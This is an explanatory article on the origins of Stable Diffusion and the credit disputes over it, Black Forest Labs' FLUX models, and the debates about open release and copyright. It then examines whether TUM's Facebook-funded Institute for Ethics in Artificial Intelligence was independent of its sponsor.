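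Stability announced access to the model for about 1,000 researchers on 10 August 2022 and released it to everyone on 22 August, according to ActuIA. Anyone could download it, change it and use it commercially. It needed 6.9 GB of graphics memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, so it could run on an ordinary gaming computer. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, by contrast, ran only on the company's own servers.

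Munich's largest contribution was the people who designed the method and Rombach's part in leading the final model. They did their earlier work in Heidelberg, and the computing power and the main dataset came from outside Munich.

### Who deserved the credit?

Ommer accused Stability of taking credit for his group's work. He told Forbes that, as far as he knew, Stability had not been aware of the project when his group created it, according to PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023). "They jumped on this wagon only later on," he said, adding that a company with a huge press department "can rebrand history". Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder and chief executive at the time, replied that the company had repeatedly and publicly described itself as a collaborator alongside the LMU group and Runway.

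The two men were partly talking about different things. Ommer was right about latent diffusion, which his group published before Stability became involved, but the model the public downloaded in August 2022 did depend on Stability. Ommer acknowledged this in LMU's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022), saying that the additional computing power and training examples had made the model one of the most powerful of its kind.

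Stability's record on giving credit is mixed. In its announcement to researchers, it named Esser and Rombach as the leaders and linked them to Runway and LMU. In its announcement of the public release, which reached a wider audience, it thanked the companies Hugging Face and CoreWeave but did not mention Runway or LMU. In November 2022 Mostaque wrote on Twitter that Stable Diffusion "came from" the LMU group; Ommer Lab's *Stable Diffusion in the Press* reproduces the post. He also called Stability a "catalyst" in an interview with Weights & Biases.

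LMU also simplified the story in its 2023 profile of Ommer, which describes Stable Diffusion as his team's own system and doesn't mention Runway or Stability AI.

Runway had its own dispute with Stability in October 2022, when Runway published version 1.5 of the model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Stability asked the site to remove the model, calling it a leak of Stability's intellectual property. The Hugging Face employee julien-c recorded the request in *Legal issue(s)*. Runway's chief executive answered that Esser and Rombach had developed Stable Diffusion, and thanked Stability for its "compute donation". Stability then withdrew the request. This did not settle who owned the intellectual property, but the original licence already allowed people to distribute modified versions.

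### Black Forest Labs

Rombach, Blattmann and Lorenz later worked for Stability and left in March 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Stability AI, Makers of Stable Diffusion, Could Be in Huge Trouble* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that Mostaque resigned the same week, after quarrels with investors and the departure of other senior staff.

Rombach and Blattmann then founded Black Forest Labs with other former colleagues. The company launched in August 2024 and has headquarters in San Francisco and Freiburg, in south-western Germany. It had raised more than $450 million by December 2025, when investors valued it at $3.25 billion, according to Sifted's *German AI startup Black Forest Labs raises $300m Series B* (2025). It had a team of 100 by October 2026, according to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026).

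Black Forest Labs released its newest model, FLUX 3.1 Image, on 3 December 2026. According to the company's *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), it makes a one-megapixel image in about three seconds. In an independent ranking, it placed 14 positions above its predecessor and ahead of the rival Nano Banana 2.1. The research behind Stable Diffusion led to one of Europe's most valuable AI companies, though the company is not based in Munich.

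### What newer image generators kept and replaced

Black Forest Labs' FLUX models still turn noise into an image over several steps, and a separate text encoder still processes the prompt. The company's *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes a model with 5.6 billion parameters that takes 50 steps in its basic version and 16 in a faster version trained to reach a similar result. The smallest build runs on graphics cards with 8 GB of memory, slightly more than Stable Diffusion needed in 2022.

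The training target is different. FLUX 3, the model family that Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) introduced in July, uses flow matching. In its simplest form, this method draws a straight line between an image and random noise:

*zₜ* = (1 − *t*) · *z* + *t* · *ε*, with *t* running from 0 to 1

The network estimates the direction of the line, *ε* − *z*, instead of the noise *ε*. The loss is still a squared error. To generate an image, the model starts at the noise end and follows the estimated direction backwards. Straighter paths generally need fewer steps.

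The 2021 design used a U-Net, a network that processes an image at several levels of detail, mainly by combining neighbouring points. FLUX.1, the first model from Black Forest Labs, kept the compressed latent but replaced the U-Net with a transformer. FLUX 3 learns from images, video and audio together, so it can generate video with matching sound. Black Forest Labs and the robotics company mimic have adapted it to control robots, which they are testing at Audi.

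### Ommer's case for open models, and his later work

Ommer argues that powerful image generators should be small enough to run on affordable computers and open for anyone to study and change. Technology companies often justify secrecy by pointing to fake news and pornography. In the 2023 LMU portrait, he replied that following this reasoning would leave the research to a handful of firms, because only they would have the algorithms and the server farms to run them. He also thinks models improve faster when many people can build on open code.

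Ommer uses the word "democratization" for the aim of reducing dependence on large companies. The argument is strongest for using a model, since individuals and university groups could run and modify Stable Diffusion without permission. Training it still took a company's cluster, so Ommer's group reduced its own dependence less than the word suggests.

Rombach makes a similar case. In June 2026 he urged leaders at a G7 meeting to make open and responsible AI development the norm, according to Black Forest Labs' *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026). His company is only partly open. Anyone can download FLUX 3 Image Klein, but Black Forest Labs offers FLUX 3.1 Image as a paid online service and licenses FLUX weights to companies that want to customise them.

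At LMU, Ommer has continued to work on image generation, paying more attention to controlling the results. The bibliography *Björn Ommer* includes a 2024 paper on steering text-to-image models with small add-on modules, and another on gradually adjusting an attribute of one subject in a picture. His group also applies computer vision to the humanities, for example to search five centuries of art and help scholars decipher cuneiform tablets. In October 2026 MCML, where he is a principal investigator, announced that he had shared in the best paper award at GCPR, a German conference on pattern recognition. He also coordinates the Bavarian science ministry's initiative on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks.

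### Misuse and copyright

In the 2021 paper, Ommer and his co-authors wrote that cheaper image generation would make it easier to spread misinformation and manipulated pictures, and that deepfakes harm women disproportionately. They also warned that generative models can reveal their training data, a serious problem if it contains personal information collected without consent.

Critics raised similar concerns when Stability released the model. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted that it lacked the filters that stopped DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures. The public version had a filter for unwanted images, but users could adjust it. According to Meyer's *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* (2022), version 2, released in November 2022, made it harder to produce sexual images, pictures of celebrities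 and imitations of particular artists. These limits could not affect copies of version 1 that people had already downloaded. The main weakness of open release as a safety policy is that a developer cannot withdraw a model after discovering how people misuse it.

Ommer objects to secrecy, and he has good reason to worry about a few companies controlling the technology. But opening the model makes it harder to prevent a different harm, the use of people's faces in fake pornography. A developer could give researchers access without letting everyone download the model, as Stability did for 12 days in August 2022.

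The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability over the training data, as Fortune (2023) reported, and so did a group of artists, according to Börsen-Zeitung. In November 2025 the High Court in London, the first court to rule on Getty's British case, largely rejected its claims. The judge found that the model did not store copies of Getty's photographs and so was not an infringing copy. During the trial Getty had dropped its claim about the training, so the ruling did not decide whether training on the photographs was lawful.

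Ommer has not taken a firm position on whether artists have rights over models trained on their work. The 2023 portrait describes the law as unclear and says he wants to give people a better creative tool, not put artists out of work. The effect on artists depends more on how their clients use the tool than on his intention.

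## Was the Facebook-funded ethics institute at TUM independent?

TUM's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) studies ethical problems that AI raises, from self-driving cars to social media. It opened in 2019 with money from Facebook, now called Meta. TUM said the gift came without conditions, but according to later press reports, the confidential contract let Facebook stop paying after the first instalment and required TUM to get the company's approval to appoint a different director. The institute was therefore less independent than TUM had claimed, although the reported terms did not let Facebook decide what the institute's researchers concluded.

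### How the institute began

Facebook announced the gift in January 2019, pledging $7.5 million (€6.5 million) over five years. Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, confirmed the support at the Digital-Life-Design conference in Munich, according to the TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence's *Facebook supports research at TUM*. The average of €1.3 million a year was large for ethics research, though it is less than 7% of MCML's annual budget.

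The Cambridge Analytica scandal had damaged Facebook's reputation. In April 2018 the company had admitted to the US Congress that the British firm had gained access to the data of up to 87 million users. Left Party members of the German parliament cited the scandal when they questioned the gift.

Christoph Lütge, who became the institute's director, had held TUM's Peter Löscher chair of business ethics since 2010 and had served on the federal government's ethics commission on automated driving. TUM placed the institute inside its Munich Center for Technology in Society, which already had 58 researchers and four professorships, according to the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 23. Januar 2019* (2019), a record of questions in the Bavarian parliament. Since 2021 the institute has belonged to the TUM School of Social Sciences and Technology, which absorbed the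 centre.

The institute officially opened on 7 October 2019. On the same day TUM presented its first six projects, which had about €2.3 million in total funding.

### What TUM and two governments promised

At the opening, TUM (2019) described Facebook's money as a donation "not subject to any conditions or expectations". Lütge had made the same case in more detail that February in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019). He said that written statements left the institute "entirely free" to choose its research, that no Facebook employee would sit on its advisory board, and that it was looking for other backers. The money would pay for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts instead of permanent professorships, he said, so the institute would be under less pressure to win a second grant and therefore to avoid antagonising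 Facebook.

Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked in January 2019 how TUM would protect the institute from its sponsor. The state science ministry answered that Facebook had set no requirements and could have no influence. An independent international advisory board would safeguard the research agenda, and TUM's code of conduct for fundraising applied to the gift.

The federal government was more guarded when it answered the Left Party in February. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München* (2019), it said that company funding in general does not call the independence of research into question, but it left the protection of academic freedom to the university. It gave no assurance about this particular contract, saying that it had no information about the agreement and that, under the constitution, judging such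 decisions was not its job.

Osgyan then asked the Bavarian government for the contract's wording. The ministry replied in July 2019 that it did not have the exact text (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019*, 2019). It said that companies may fund research only if they cannot influence its content, and that this condition was met. It based this assurance only on what TUM had told it, so it could not have noticed a clause that TUM had not mentioned.

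### The contract

By January 2020 parts of the contract had reached the press. Christian Kreiß, an economics professor at Aalen University who has written a book on company-funded research, described it in Der Tagesspiegel. Under the contract, TUM needed Facebook's prior written approval to appoint a director other than Lütge. The Süddeutsche Zeitung, Munich's main daily, also reported on the contract, including Facebook's right to end its funding after the first payment.

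*How Big Tech Charms and Bullies European Politicians, Journalists and Academics*, by Nicolas Kayser-Bril, gives a slightly different account of the Süddeutsche Zeitung's findings. Kayser-Bril writes for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decision-making and has had its own disputes with Facebook. He says the company could withhold money from year to year if it disliked the institute's personnel, whereas the other reports describe separate rights to stop paying and to approve a new director. In either account, Facebook had a say in who ran the institute and could enforce it by withholding money.

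If these reports are accurate, TUM's statement that the gift was free of conditions was false, though Facebook may still have been unable to dictate research results.

The clause about the director has a reasonable defence. Funders, including public ones, often tie a grant to a particular researcher because they are paying for that person's expertise. But such grants usually pay for one researcher's project, while this clause covered the head of a university institute whose subject included the sponsor's own products. TUM had also told the public that no such clause existed. If TUM had published the contract in January 2019, critics could have argued then about whether the clause was acceptable, but they discovered it only after the institute had opened.

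### Did Facebook control the findings, the staff or the money?

The available evidence favours TUM on the independence of the institute's findings. A Facebook spokesperson told Oscar Williams (2019), in *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence…*, that the institute would not have to report to the company on the selection or publication of its work. None of the reported contract terms contradict this. The assurance comes from Facebook itself, but critics of the gift mostly worried about subtler kinds of influence.

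*How Google quietly funds Europe's leading tech policy institutes* (Clarke, Williams and Swindels, 2021) investigated six European institutes that had taken money from large technology companies, and named the IEAI as an example. Researchers at institutions with such funding said they felt no outward pressure to go easy on their sponsors. But one of them, speaking anonymously, said that companies look for uncritical academics who may already share their views, and then cultivate them.

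Kreiß had made a similar argument about Munich before the contract leaked. The journalist Thomas Schuler quoted him in The German Times as expecting TUM to do "flawless industry-relevant research". He was concerned that Facebook had picked a professor without any open competition. He argued that if large companies can each choose the professors whose opinions suit them best, they never need to interfere, and the research as a whole would be honest but lean towards industry.

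Lütge's published views make Kreiß's argument plausible. In DWIH New York's *An Interview with Christoph Lütge*, he said that regulation of digital markets "should be approached with caution" and that he preferred to begin with ethical guidelines. A company facing new laws would welcome that position. He did not oppose all regulation, however, and thought that the EU's data protection law could increase trust in digital technology. Nothing suggests that he adopted either view for Facebook's sake. Kreiß's argument does not depend on that, because it is about which sincere opinions receive €6.5 million in funding.

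Facebook's right to stop paying weakens Lütge's point about temporary staff. He was right that an institute without permanent posts has less need of a second grant after five years, but its researchers would still depend on the next payment during those years. A German doctorate usually takes at least three years, and the first six projects alone had funding equal to more than a third of Facebook's pledge. Kayser-Bril notes that tenured professors in Europe have less to fear from corporate sponsors. Lütge planned to hire doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, who had the least protection because they have no tenure.

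Critics often point to the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank that Google funded. In 2017 it parted with a team of researchers after one of them praised an EU fine against Google. Google denied any part in the decision. The case shows why a sponsor's power to withdraw funding matters even if it has no right to edit papers. Kayser-Bril does not report that Facebook ever used its power over the Munich institute.

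The IEAI started with Facebook as its only announced sponsor, and depending on a single company increased the risk to its independence. The Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin had accepted almost €14 million from Google by 2021, about twice Facebook's pledge to TUM. But Google supplied only a third of that institute's third-party funding, according to Clarke and colleagues, so it had other outside money if Google left.

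### Which topics did the institute choose?

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, then Facebook's director of applied machine learning, wrote in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute* that the company would "help offer an industry perspective on academic research proposals". A TUM spokesperson told Williams that researchers could ignore this advice. The advisory board could include people from industry, but not from Facebook.

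The first six projects do not look like a list drawn up to spare the sponsor. TUM described them as follows:

- software for self-driving cars that turns ethical theories into choices of speed and direction, including when a collision is unavoidable, with tests in a simulator;
- the use of machine learning to help doctors with decisions such as whether to prescribe a drug;
- the spread of hate speech and fake news on social media;
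- automated messages that try to persuade people who spread fake news to reconsider;
- proposals for regulating and certifying AI software;
- factory systems that adapt to workers' strengths and needs, and the feeling of constant surveillance that such systems can create.

Two of these projects concern Facebook's line of business. The one on hate speech and fake news aimed to model how outrage spreads, examine who is responsible for it and consider ways of monitoring it. In its summary, TUM acknowledged that the platforms' own algorithms probably play an important part, so the project could have led to uncomfortable conclusions for Facebook. The project on automated messages looked for a remedy in users' behaviour, which is easier for a platform to accept, though it also aimed to examine whether such messages invade people's privacy. Neither summary mentions Facebook by name.

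These were plans, and a list of approved projects doesn't show which ideas researchers never proposed. Julia Powles, a technology law scholar at the University of Western Australia, told Williams that some of the hardest ethical questions about AI lay with Facebook itself. She described its business model as targeting people based on surveillance of their daily lives. None of the six summaries mentions targeted advertising. With only six projects, that could easily be chance, but critics were concerned about this kind of gap. Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the European Commission, told Clarke and colleagues that company money can affect "the kind of questions you ask yourself" as well as the answers.

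Such funding is common at other universities, but there is less evidence of its effects. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) examined computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. It reports that 58% of those working on AI ethics looked to large technology companies for money, and infers that the companies can influence what they work on. The figure shows that the companies had an opportunity to influence these professors, but not that they did. The paper also notes that technology companies' growing interest in all kinds of AI research may be a confounding factor.

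### Was it ethics washing?

Critics also accused Facebook of ethics washing. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines this as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would require real concessions. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who sat on the EU's expert group on AI, applied the charge to the TUM institute in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019): "Nobody believes that this is a sincere initiative by Facebook." He thought TUM had badly damaged its reputation by taking the money.

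Lütge replied that the outcome matters more than the company's motives. He acknowledged that companies sometimes pay for academic guidance to help them avoid regulation, but said Facebook had made clear it was willing to accept government oversight. He saw nothing unethical in the company improving its image if the research also made algorithms fairer and safer. He also warned that Facebook could not hand over the money and then ignore the institute's findings.

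His answer defends the research well, but the gift less well. Ethics washing does not require biased research, because an institute known to be independent does more for its sponsor's reputation than one that everybody regards as a mouthpiece. Proof of independence would therefore not have settled Metzinger's complaint. If outcomes are what count, they include any effect on public scrutiny and new laws, as well as the value of the papers.

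Chris Köver called the gift a successful marketing measure in *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert*, an article for the digital rights site netzpolitik.org. German media from the evening television news to the Süddeutsche Zeitung had reported Facebook's commitment to ethics, which she considered a cheap image campaign for a company of its size. This was a fair description of the first few days. Within weeks, though, the gift had also led to hostile questions in two parliaments and articles about whether Facebook was buying goodwill, so its value as publicity is doubtful. It also did not keep regulation away, since the EU later passed the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. It is much harder to know whether industry-funded ethics research made those laws milder.

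Virginia Dignum, then at Delft University of Technology, had worked with Lütge on AI guidelines. She told Times Higher Education that universities must be "very aware" of ethics washing, but that she knew too little about the institute to judge it. TUM kept the contract confidential, so few outsiders could have known enough to judge.

### AI ethics with public money

Magnus Rattray, who directed the University of Manchester's Data Science Institute, said at the conference where Metzinger spoke that technology companies should instead pay tax, which governments should use to fund centres of this kind. Munich has some publicly funded research on AI ethics. Sven Nyholm is professor of the ethics of AI at LMU, and Benjamin Lange leads a junior research group on the subject at MCML, which the federal government and Bavaria fund.

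The main advantage of this arrangement is that neither government sells the products that the researchers assess. It also separates funding from hiring. German universities normally advertise a professorship and have a committee compare the candidates, which addresses Kreiß's complaint that Facebook's money went to one professor without competition.

Publicly funded researchers also face some pressures. Governments use AI and write the laws on it, so they have an interest in research on both. MCML's junior groups are temporary, so their members must look for the next job or grant, as Lütge's researchers did.
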